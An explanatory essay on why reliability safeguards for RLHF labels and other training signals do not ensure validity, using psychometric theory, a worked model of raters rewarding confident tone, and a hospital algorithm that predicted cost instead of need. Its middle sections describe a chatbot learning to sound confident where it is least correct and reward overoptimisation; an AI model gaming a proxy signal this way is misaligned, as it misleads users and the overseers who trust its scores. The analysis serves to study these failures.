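# Whether procedural safeguards on a training signal ensure it measures the intended quantity

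## Training signals, four safeguards, and the difference between reliability and validity

A training signal is the set of labels, scores or test results that an AI model learns to predict or maximise. Developers rely on such signals because they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or an accurate estimate of a patient's medical need. People can judge examples, though, and a model can learn from their judgements. The intended quantity is what developers want the signal to measure, such as helpfulness, correctness or need. If the signal measures something else, training makes the model better at something its developers did not want.

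Organisations that collect labels rely mostly on procedure to ensure that the labels measure the intended quantity. Raters work separately and follow the same written rules, auditors check their work, and engineers use the finished labels in training without changing them. Each safeguard catches a real kind of failure. Whether a signal can satisfy all four and still measure the wrong thing is a version of an older question. Researchers in psychology and education have argued for a century about how to tell whether a test measures what its makers say it does. They distinguish reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result, from validity, the degree to which a measurement reflects the intended quantity.

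### How a judgement becomes a training signal

Chatbots are the fullest example. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the resulting data a "proxy signal", arguing that no single reward function can capture human preferences.

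Developers first choose a concept, such as helpfulness, and write instructions for raters on how to recognise it. If an outside vendor supplies the raters, the developer and vendor agree on long documents covering corner cases and priorities. Raters then read a prompt with two candidate answers and mark which they prefer, for example on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice. The team then combines the ratings, and may keep the majority verdict if several people rated the same item. It may also discard information, as in some early RLHF work that reduced eight-point ratings to a single bit, A or B, before training.

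The developers use those bits to fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. The standard recipe sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the scores of the two answers. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot itself, usually without further involvement from the raters, by rewarding it for answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot is therefore trained to maximise a score that predicts those bits, each of which summarises a mark that a rater made while following someone else's instructions about helpfulness.

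Other signals skip some of these steps. Software tests need no raters, and a hospital's billing records need no reward model. But someone still had to choose the concept to measure and a proxy for it.

### The four safeguards

| Safeguard | How developers check it | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of raters | Each rater judges alone, blind to the others' answers | Copying, deference, one person's slip spreading to the rest |
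| Reproducible application | The same rater labels an item again, or several raters label it, and an agreement statistic compares the results | Vague rules, whim, fatigue |
| Audited quality | Managers mix in gold items, which have reference answers, and a reviewer settles disputes (adjudication) | Careless or badly trained raters, misread instructions |
| Faithful carry-forward | Provenance records trace each label from rater to training set, and held-out accuracy shows how often the model predicts labels it did not train on | Lost, swapped or altered labels, or a model that failed to learn them |

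Using separate raters helps because their random errors cancel when their ratings are averaged. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate this with a ruler. Each reading of a person's height equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. When raters confer, averaging works less well because one person's mistake can spread to the others' answers. Raters who work apart may still share an error, for example because they all read the same misleading instruction, and averaging does not remove it. Jacobs and Wallach also discuss heights reported on dating sites, which both men and women overstate, men by more. Averaging more profiles would give a more precise estimate, but it would still be too high.

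Agreement statistics exist because raw agreement flatters raters. Suppose two people must say whether a picture contains a guitar, and both ignore the picture and flip a coin. They will agree about half the time. If each rolls a die instead and answers yes only on a six, they will agree 72% of the time, a calculation that appears in the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

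κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The die-rollers score zero. Raters who agree on 90% of items, where chance alone would produce 72% agreement, score about 0.64. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to larger groups of raters and other kinds of scale. Both statistics are calculated only from the ratings, so two raters who make the same mistakes get the same credit as two who are right.

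Gold items come closer to checking correctness because they compare a label with a reference answer. But the reference answers usually come from experts, who are human, as the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog points out. Experts make mistakes and encounter ambiguous items, and the concept they are labeling may change over time. For example, shown a picture of a Lego musician, one expert might count the toy instrument as a guitar and another might not. If so, the concept is likely not defined clearly enough to audit labels against.

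Held-out accuracy, the usual check on carry-forward, measures how well a reward model predicts the raters' labels. A model that predicted every label correctly would therefore reproduce the raters' mistakes too. Provenance records show where a label came from and that nobody altered it afterward, but they don't show that the label is right.

### Reliability and validity on a bathroom scale

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog explains reliability and validity with a bathroom scale. The scale is reliable if it gives the same number each time someone steps on it several times in a row. If the number varies, averaging several readings will help. If a weighing at the doctor's office shows that the home scale is five pounds off, the home scale has lost some validity, and repeated weighing won't restore it. A household might also believe that the scale measures height. Its readings would look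 plausible because taller people tend to weigh more, but a better scale would only improve the measurement of weight, not turn it into a measurement of height.

In classical test theory, as Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay (2025) describe it in *Measuring Constructs*, reliability is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. Despite its name, a true score is the average value an instrument would show over endless repetitions, which need not be the actual value of anything. On a scale that reads five pounds heavy, a 150-pound person has a true score of 155. Reliability can therefore reach its maximum of 1 while every reading is wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as raters, likewise treats random errors as a matter of reliability and systematic errors as a matter of validity.

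Poor reliability limits validity, because an instrument whose readings vary at random cannot track anything closely. However, a reliable instrument may still not measure the intended quantity at all.

Independence and reproducible application protect reliability. Faithful carry-forward preserves whatever the labels contain, including any errors. The audit checks validity only to the extent that its reference answers are valid, and the people who wrote the instructions often wrote those answers too. A team chooses the concept and words the instructions before the first rating, and it can run all four checks without reconsidering either.

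### Evidence for validity

Researchers look for several kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. A measure has content validity if it covers the whole concept and nothing else. Income lacks content validity as a measure of socioeconomic status because it leaves out wealth and education. Convergent validity means that the measure correlates with validated measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity means that it does not track things unrelated to the concept. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related outcomes that were not used to build it. Researchers also consider the consequences of using the measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe how American school districts encouraged teachers to teach to the test by judging them on their pupils' test scores.

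Convergent evidence can mislead when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Arrests miss crimes that the police never solve and include people who did nothing. COMPAS would probably correlate well with any other score that relied on arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such a correlation gives a false sense of security. Agreement among raters can also mislead when the raters share a flaw.

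In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick identified two ways a measure can go wrong. It can leave out part of the concept (construct underrepresentation), or it can pick up something extra (construct-irrelevant variance). He described the extra part as "excess reliable variance", meaning that it recurs when the measurement is repeated. A science test with needlessly hard prose, for example, will lower poor readers' scores every time they take it. Preference data may have the same problem. Lambert lists flattery, wordiness and formatting among the habits that raters may reward, and observes that such biases often fall outside the criteria raters are given. Checking whether raters followed the criteria would then miss these biases.

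### What makes a measure valid

Theorists agree on most of this evidence but disagree about what it shows. The modern debate begins with Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Psychologists at the time mostly validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, an outside standard they already trusted. Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with qualities that have no adequate criterion. They called such a quality a construct, "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and doubted that the available criteria deserved to be treated as standards. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that has patients copy a figure, and looks for those who count its dots, may be no worse a measure of rigidity. Only habit makes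 the psychiatrist's rating the standard for judging the test, and the same could be said of an expert's gold label.

They proposed using a web of predictions, which they called a nomological network, instead of a criterion. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. If it also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, ambition becomes the less likely explanation. On this account, validation is ordinary science and can overturn the standard it started from. People first judged the thermometer against their own sense of hot and cold, but they stopped treating that sense as the standard once the thermometer's readings proved more regular and physicists had a theory to explain them.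 Later writers have doubts about the network. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes replacing it with evaluating theories by how well they explain.

Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a test's scores and the actions that follow, rather than to the test itself. Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned this into a method in which the tester spells out and defends each inference from score to conclusion. American professional bodies have adopted much the same position. Their joint standards, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Messick meant "score" broadly enough to include judgements of the quality of artistic products, so the term also covers raters' marks on a chatbot's answers. The same marks might be valid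 evidence that raters liked the answers and poor evidence that the answers were true. Critics object that the definition combines too much. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that it joins two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it.

A third position again treats validity as a property of the test. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Correlation alone is not enough. Suppose that raters respond only to a confident tone, and that confident answers happen to be correct more often. Their labels will correlate with correctness, although correctness causes none of the variation in them. On this view, the labels do not measure correctness.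 This matters for a training signal because training changes the answers. If a model learns to sound confident regardless of the facts, the correlation between the labels and correctness breaks down.

The causal view is clear, but its first condition is that the measured attribute exists. Weight exists whatever anyone thinks of it, while it is less obvious that helpfulness exists apart from the people who find things helpful. Hoyle and colleagues note that most constructs in social psychology depend on convention and shared interpretation, and that a pragmatist will ask only whether a measure supports useful predictions and interventions. Under any of the three accounts, though, one has to look beyond the rating procedure to decide whether a signal is valid.

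### Operationalism

Operationalism, read strictly, implies that the four safeguards are sufficient, because carrying out the procedure faithfully is measuring the quantity. The physicist Percy Bridgman stated the doctrine in 1927, when he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". He was led towards this view by his own work, which produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where no one could measure it. On this strict reading, helpfulness is whatever these raters choose under these instructions. The question of validity then disappears, because a method that defines its concept is automatically valid, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) credits to the philosopher Donald Gillies.

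Operationalism is honest in one respect, since a company that says only "our raters preferred these answers" can back up that claim. But if the operations define the concept, then new instructions define a new concept, and the company can no longer say that its revised guidelines measure helpfulness better than the old ones did. Bridgman accepted the equivalent for length, treating length by ruler and length by light signal as strictly two concepts. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, objected that concepts would multiply without end. The operationalist also has no way to say that a measurement is mistaken. If a model learns to win raters over with false answers, its helpfulness has by definition increased. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about hunger, which some psychologists had defined as time since the last feeding. A researcher interested in the tissues' need for food will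 reject that definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent.

Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula, out of context, was "obviously going too far". Later psychologists kept the useful part of the idea. They wrote down the exact procedure and treated it as a provisional guide to the concept. Developers who publish their rating guidelines can do the same without claiming that the guidelines define helpfulness.

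### The vocabulary reaches machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach, of the University of Michigan and Microsoft Research, argued that computer scientists had in effect been operationalists by accident, because they fitted models to arrests, costs or test scores and then treated these as crime, need or teaching. In one of their examples, Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling window. If the window included two monthly pay packets of £1,000, the claimant looked twice as well off. This is a failure of reliability, and rerunning the calculation from different start dates would have exposed it. Another of their examples, the risk assessment tool COMPAS, shows a failure of validity, since it could give the same defendant the same score every day and still be measuring arrests instead of crime.

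Jacobs and Wallach also distinguished predictive validity from accuracy on held-out data, the test that machine learning relies on most. High held-out accuracy shows that a model can predict more labels of the same kind, so it cannot establish predictive validity, which requires predicting something outside the measure. Their argument is persuasive as a diagnosis but less well supported as a guide to prevention, because they worked from harms that others had already uncovered. We cannot tell how many of those harms a team with the right vocabulary would have caught in advance.

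In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality, dating from 1972 to 2026, and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue mainly that teams mistake agreement between annotators for quality, although annotators can agree while misreading the concept in the same way. Seven of the ten interviewees had calculated agreement between raters, and four had compared labels with gold-standard ones. Four said that high agreement does not necessarily mean correct labels, but teams still pursued it, largely because reviewers and other outsiders expect it. The interviewees all held research roles in North America, so this small sample cannot show how common the practice is in commercial labelling.

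Checks other than agreement between annotators are rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported asking the same annotator to label an item again. Many of those papers involve no annotation, so the rate among relevant ones must be higher. Eight interviewees informally looked over a sample of labels without recording the result. None reported checking whether labels were correlated with something they should not be, though earlier researchers who did found they could predict which annotator had written particular examples in widely used language benchmarks.

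Low agreement among annotators can also mislead managers if they treat it as carelessness. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five problems: an annotator's error, ambiguous instructions, data that do not contain the answer, a question that depends on personal values, and annotators who are the wrong people for the task. Retraining or dismissing annotators does not fix ambiguous instructions, yet Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting the work and withholding pay.

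One interviewee said her team made the opposite trade-off when labelling trial transcripts for sexual stereotypes about women. Lawyers' interruptions made it hard to agree on where one reference ended and the next began, so the team switched to labelling longer passages, expecting agreement to improve. A remark that came up three times in an exchange now counted only once, although, as she pointed out, repetition is part of what affects a listener.

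## A worked example in which every safeguard holds and the signal is wrong

A small model with invented numbers shows how labels can pass all four checks and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a company pays people to score a chatbot's answers and wants the scores to measure correctness. All the raters also like a confident tone, whether or not the answer is correct. Each rating is then the sum of three parts:

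rating = T + B + e

T is the correctness of the answer, which is the intended quantity, and B is the confidence of its tone. Both are properties of the answer, so everyone who rates it responds to the same T and B. The private error e, such as a slip or the effect of a bad mood, differs from rater to rater and from answer to answer. Across the answers, T and B each have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, and e has a variance of 2. The three are unrelated, so a confident answer is no more likely to be correct than a hesitant one.

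### What averaging removes

The variances of unrelated quantities add, so one rater's scores have a variance of 4. Half of that comes from T and B, which would recur if someone else rated the same answers, so the reliability is 0.50. The rating's correlation with T is their covariance, 1, divided by the product of their standard deviations, 1 × 2, so it is also 0.50.

If the company averages ratings from 20 raters, T and B stay the same, but the variance of the private error falls to 2/20, or 0.1. Reliability rises to 2/2.1, about 0.95. The correlation with T rises only to 1/√2.1, about 0.69, and adding more raters cannot raise it above 1/√2, about 0.71.

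| Ratings | Reliability | Correlation with T |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Average of 20 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Average of 100 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited raters | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In classical test theory, the true score of an answer is therefore T + B. The Personality Project, an online psychometrics text, gives sexing young chickens as the classic example of errors that do not average to zero. A sorter who misjudges a male chick can only call it female, so the errors on male chicks all go in the same direction.

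A shared bias does this damage only if it varies from answer to answer. Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* that judges who are equally generous to every model on a leaderboard do not change which model wins. Raters who like confidence are more generous to confident answers, and that changes the ranking.

### How the labels pass an audit

The raters in this example work alone, and their private errors are unrelated, so independence holds. The procedure is also reproducible, because a second panel of 20 would produce averages that correlate at 0.95 with the first panel's.

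For the quality audit, suppose a few experts write the reference scores for the gold items. They are careful, and their private error has a variance of only 0.1, but they like a confident tone as much as the raters do. Their reference scores therefore also equal T + B plus a small error. The panel's averages correlate with these scores at 0.95, so the labels pass. If the experts had known T exactly and ignored tone, the correlation would have been 0.69, which is much too low to be explained by the private errors of 20 people.

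The audit can rank the better of two raters lower. A rater who ignored tone would give ratings of T + e, which correlate with correctness at 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a colleague who likes confidence. But the first rater's correlation with the experts' references is only 0.40, while the colleague's is 0.69. A manager who retrained or dismissed the raters furthest from the references would lose the ratings that measured correctness best.

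Real reference panels can each be reliable and still disagree with each other. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares the same AI judge with two human panels that had rated the same items, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83. The judge looked strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other. The comparison covers a single dataset and does not establish which panel was right, if either was, but it shows that an audit's result can depend on who wrote the reference answers.

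Faithful carry-forward also holds. An exact copy of the labels correlates with T just as strongly as the labels do. A reward model might drop the private errors, which it cannot predict, and learn T + B perfectly. It would then correlate at 0.98 with the panel's averages on held-out answers and at 0.71 with correctness.

### When training changes the answers

A correlation of 0.69 is still useful. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best-scoring of ten answers will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations more correct than a typical answer, and the best of a hundred about 1.7. The signal becomes a problem when the company trains the chatbot on it, because training changes the chatbot's answers.

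Suppose that the chatbot finds it easier to sound sure than to be right, and that it sounds surest where it knows least. In the new answers B has a variance of 9 and correlates at −0.5 with T, whose variance is still 1. The covariance of T and B is −0.5 × 1 × 3, or −1.5, and the average of 20 ratings has this variance:

1 + 9 + 2 × (−1.5) + 0.1 = 7.1

The average's variance is now 7.1, and all but 0.1 of that recurs from panel to panel, so reliability has risen to 0.99. But the average's covariance with T is now 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and their correlation is −0.5/√7.1, or about −0.19. The higher-scoring of these answers therefore tend to be less correct. The best-scoring of ten answers is on average 0.29 standard deviations below the mean in correctness, and the best-scoring of a hundred is 0.47 below, so selecting from more answers makes the result worse on average.

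A manager watching the usual statistics would see progress, since even a single rater's reliability has risen from 0.50 to 0.78. It rose because the answers now differ more in tone, which all the raters notice and reward, not because anyone has become more careful.

The reversal depends on the negative correlation between B and T. If B had grown to a variance of 9 but stayed unrelated to T, the scores would still correlate at 0.31 with correctness, and selecting on them would still help a little. With a correlation of −0.5, the scores' correlation with correctness falls to zero when B's variance reaches 4 and turns negative above that, although the scores have a reliability of 0.97 at that point. The model assumes these changes rather than predicting them, and it doesn't establish whether training also raised the average correctness of all answers. In experiments with reward models, researchers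 have measured the real counterpart, called overoptimisation, in which a score keeps rising while the intended quantity stalls or falls.

### How many raters a panel is worth

The raters never confer, yet their errors are correlated. In the original answers, before training, each rater's departure from T is B + e, which has a variance of 3. Any two raters have B in common, with its variance of 1, so their errors correlate at r = 1/3. For n raters whose errors each have variance v and correlate at r, the variance of the average error is:

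v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the errors were unrelated, the average of m raters would have an error variance of v/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of raters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The company's 20 raters are equivalent to 2.7 raters with unrelated errors. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited panel is equivalent to only three such raters.

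Arbuzov applies the same formula to twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their verdicts removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it reduces their private noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's. The average is therefore much steadier than one evaluator's verdict but almost as biased. The formula also applies to repeated ratings by a language model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), increasing the ratings from ten to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123 for the model whose ratings were most correlated.

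Whether recruiting different people would help depends on where the bias comes from. Arbuzov separates the bias that every evaluator has from the bias that only the members of a particular panel share, for example because they trained together. Raters from elsewhere will lower r if liking confidence is a habit of one vendor's staff, but not if almost everyone likes confidence. The company can see from its ratings that two raters' scores correlate at 0.50, but it would have to know T to learn that r, the correlation between their errors, is 0.33.

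### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a large panel is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 21 voters is right about 83% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

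Having raters work separately does not satisfy the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes causal independence, where votes do not influence one another, from the probabilistic independence that the theorem requires. A secret ballot provides causal independence, but jurors who heard the same convincing liar will still tend to be wrong together, and so will raters who read the same confident wrong answer.

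One repair is to treat each set of shared circumstances separately. Among answers with the same tone, for instance, the raters' remaining errors are unrelated again. But the theorem then requires raters to be right more often than not in every set of circumstances, including when a false answer is worded confidently, which is unlikely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call voter independence "notoriously violated", proved a version with weaker premises, which require, roughly, that circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which circumstances favour the truth, plus half of any neutral cases.

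Suppose that tone leads raters toward the right judgment on 80% of items, where each rater is right 70% of the time, and toward the wrong one on the other 20%, where each is right 30% of the time. A single rater is right on 62% of all items. A majority of 21 is right on 78%, and no panel can exceed 80%. But on the items where tone misleads, accuracy falls from 30% for one rater to under 3% for a majority of 21. The larger panel's overall advantage would shrink, and could vanish, if training taught the chatbot to write more answers with a misleading tone.

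Keeping raters apart also stops them from sharing what they find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deliberation lets people pool their sources. If the raters could talk, one who had looked up the facts could tell the others that a confident answer was false.

### Reliability as an upper limit on validity

The safeguards still matter, because an unreliable measure cannot be very valid. Lane, in *Measurement*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, includes this upper limit among the basics of the subject. It follows from splitting a rating into the part that recurs, here T + B, and the private error. The private error is unrelated to T, so it weakens the correlation only by adding variance:

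correlation of rating with T = √reliability × correlation of recurring part with T

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the rating's correlation with T cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. For the average of 20 raters, the formula gives 0.98 × 0.71, or 0.69. More raters and better training would bring the 0.98 closer to 1, but the 0.71 would not change as long as everyone rewards tone in the same way.

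Without the safeguards the company would be worse off. If hasty, untrained raters had private errors with a variance of 18, one rater's reliability would be 0.10 and the correlation of that rater's scores with correctness would be 0.22. Scores that unreliable cannot correlate above 0.32 with any property of the answers. With the original numbers, the average of 20 raters who all like confidence correlates 0.69 with correctness, compared with 0.58 for one rater who ignores confidence. The average of two raters who ignore it correlates 0.71, which is the upper limit for any number of raters who like confidence.

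Researchers who train models to predict human ratings use the bound as a "noise ceiling". *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a paper about how safe streets look to people, computes the ceiling by randomly splitting each image's raters into two halves and correlating the halves' averages. The paper adds that such a ceiling limits agreement with that population of raters, not with "some idealised universal perceiver". A bias shared by the whole population appears in both halves and raises the estimate of reliability.

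### Separating values from errors

Studying the ratings more closely would not reveal B. If correctness had a variance of 2 and tone had no effect, the ratings would have the same variance and the same correlation between raters. A developer who measured tone separately would find that it predicts the ratings, but this would not show whether the raters misjudge correctness or simply value confidence.

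Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what a person does and infers a reward function, a numerical description of what the person wants. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. They assume that the program already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would not help. The program still has to work out which p and R produced the behaviour.

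Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob, and her call fits two motives that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want money and think, from the odds, that she has the better hand, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better.

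When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a pair, and they show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. One describes a person who wants nothing and acts by rote, and another describes a person whose only wish is to do exactly what they already do. Every sensible pair (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R), which describes a person who wants the opposite and acts against that wish. The mirror image of an ordinary rater wants false answers and always marks the ones they don't want. This implausible explanation fits the marks perfectly and takes only a few more symbols to write down.

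More records of the same kind do not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would leave identical records but call for different actions. Any method that uses only the records must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so in at least one world the method chooses the wrong action at least half the time.

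Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this part as a conjecture, and critics reply that a sensible explanation can be intricate and still be the shortest way to generate intricate behaviour. The critics add that similar reasoning would count against physics, since anyone can "explain" the history of the universe by listing every event as an initial condition. Defenders answer that a theory that only has to predict behaviour doesn't need to separate p from R, but a program meant to serve someone's values does. The critics have a good case against the conjecture, but their objection does not rule out the mirror image.

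People judge one another's motives, often with some agreement, so they must be making assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried several. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which does not rule out the mirror image. They then added either that the person is close to optimal or that the program already knows what the person wants in some tasks. In tests on simulated people with known biases, learning how a person plans gave better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was small compared with the accuracy they lost by replacing an exact planning method with a neural network.

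Both added assumptions have counterparts in labelling. A company that trusts its raters because they are mostly right assumes that they are close to optimal. Gold items provide cases in which the right answer is already known, if the references measure T.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) takes a more optimistic view, holding that people's values form a rational structure. Someone who wants an end usually also values the means to it, so a program could infer many values from a few. This may well reduce the number of values it must learn directly. But the inference relies on the normative assumption that people reason sensibly from ends to means, and it requires that someone has measured the first few values accurately.

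Changing what people experience can sometimes reveal a bias that observation misses. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose the person overlooks half of all successes. Options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time will seem to succeed 40% and 20% of the time, and the person will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options really do succeed at those lower rates. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which person it is. If the person instead discounts bad news about a favoured option, the observer can make that option fail repeatedly and see whether the person keeps choosing it when an unbiased person would give it up. This test can't detect overlooked successes, because a person with that bias still notices every failure, just as an unbiased person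 does.

In the T + B + e model, the matching intervention is to rewrite answers in a more confident tone without changing the facts, then have raters score both versions. T stays fixed, so any consistent rise in the ratings comes from B. The company would have to suspect tone before running this test, and it could call the rise an error only if it had already decided that tone isn't part of what it wants.

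## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

In the worked example, the raters' preference for confident answers made the labels a less accurate measure of correctness, and nobody could have detected this from the labels alone. American hospitals have used a real label with a similar flaw to decide which patients get extra care. This label was a sum of money, and researchers found the flaw because they could compare it with medical records.

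### From benefit to need to cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra primary care appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products, which the news site Government Technology identifies as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

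To predict benefit directly, a developer would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems avoid this by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. As Jacobs and Wallach note, many developers then equate the greatest needs with the greatest costs, which replaces an unobservable quantity with one that insurers already record.

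The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

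### Why cost looked like a good label

Cost does well on the safeguards that apply to it. Rater independence does not directly apply, because nobody rated the patients' needs. The label is reproducible, since anyone who adds up the same claims will get the same total. An auditor can also trace that total back to individual bills. Obermeyer and colleagues do not report whether anyone had audited these claims, though they describe costs in general as well measured. Their comparison of predicted and actual spending shows that the algorithm carried the label forward faithfully.

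Cost is also convenient. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what to predict. Their criteria were validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required, and they sometimes replaced a target because it was hard to predict. Cost probably does better than most measures of health on the four criteria other than validity. It was also the industry's standard for comparing algorithms. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it scored them on how accurately they predicted cost.

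### Sicker patients at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores, claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared each patient's score with the number of chronic conditions active in the year the score was meant to predict.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. A count of conditions leaves out their severity, so the researchers also looked at blood tests and blood pressure. Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The gap in systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg, and the gap in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points. Earlier medical studies suggest that differences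 of that size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on patients' actual illnesses, which would not be available to a model in advance, and it never moved a sick White patient from below the threshold to above it. The 46.5% therefore shows how large the gap was, and a retrained model would probably not reach it.

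### Why checks against cost found nothing

The algorithm predicted its label, cost, about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Counting the Black patients above the automatic threshold would also have been reassuring, since they made up 17.7% of that group but about 12% of the sample.

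The fault arose because the relationship between cost and illness differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Black patients overall still cost more on average, $8,442 compared with $7,540, because they were sicker. More of their costs came from emergency visits and dialysis, and less from specialists and inpatient surgery. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poor transport, competing demands from jobs and children, mistrust of the health system and doctors' own biases may explain the lower spending at the same level of illness, but they could not determine how much each contributed. In one randomised trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

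A patient's spending reflects need, access to care and chance. Adding up more bills reduces the effect of chance, but poor access can lower every bill. An accurate prediction of spending will therefore understate the needs of people who have trouble getting care. Excluding race from the inputs did not prevent this, because the algorithm could still predict the difference in cost from the other inputs.

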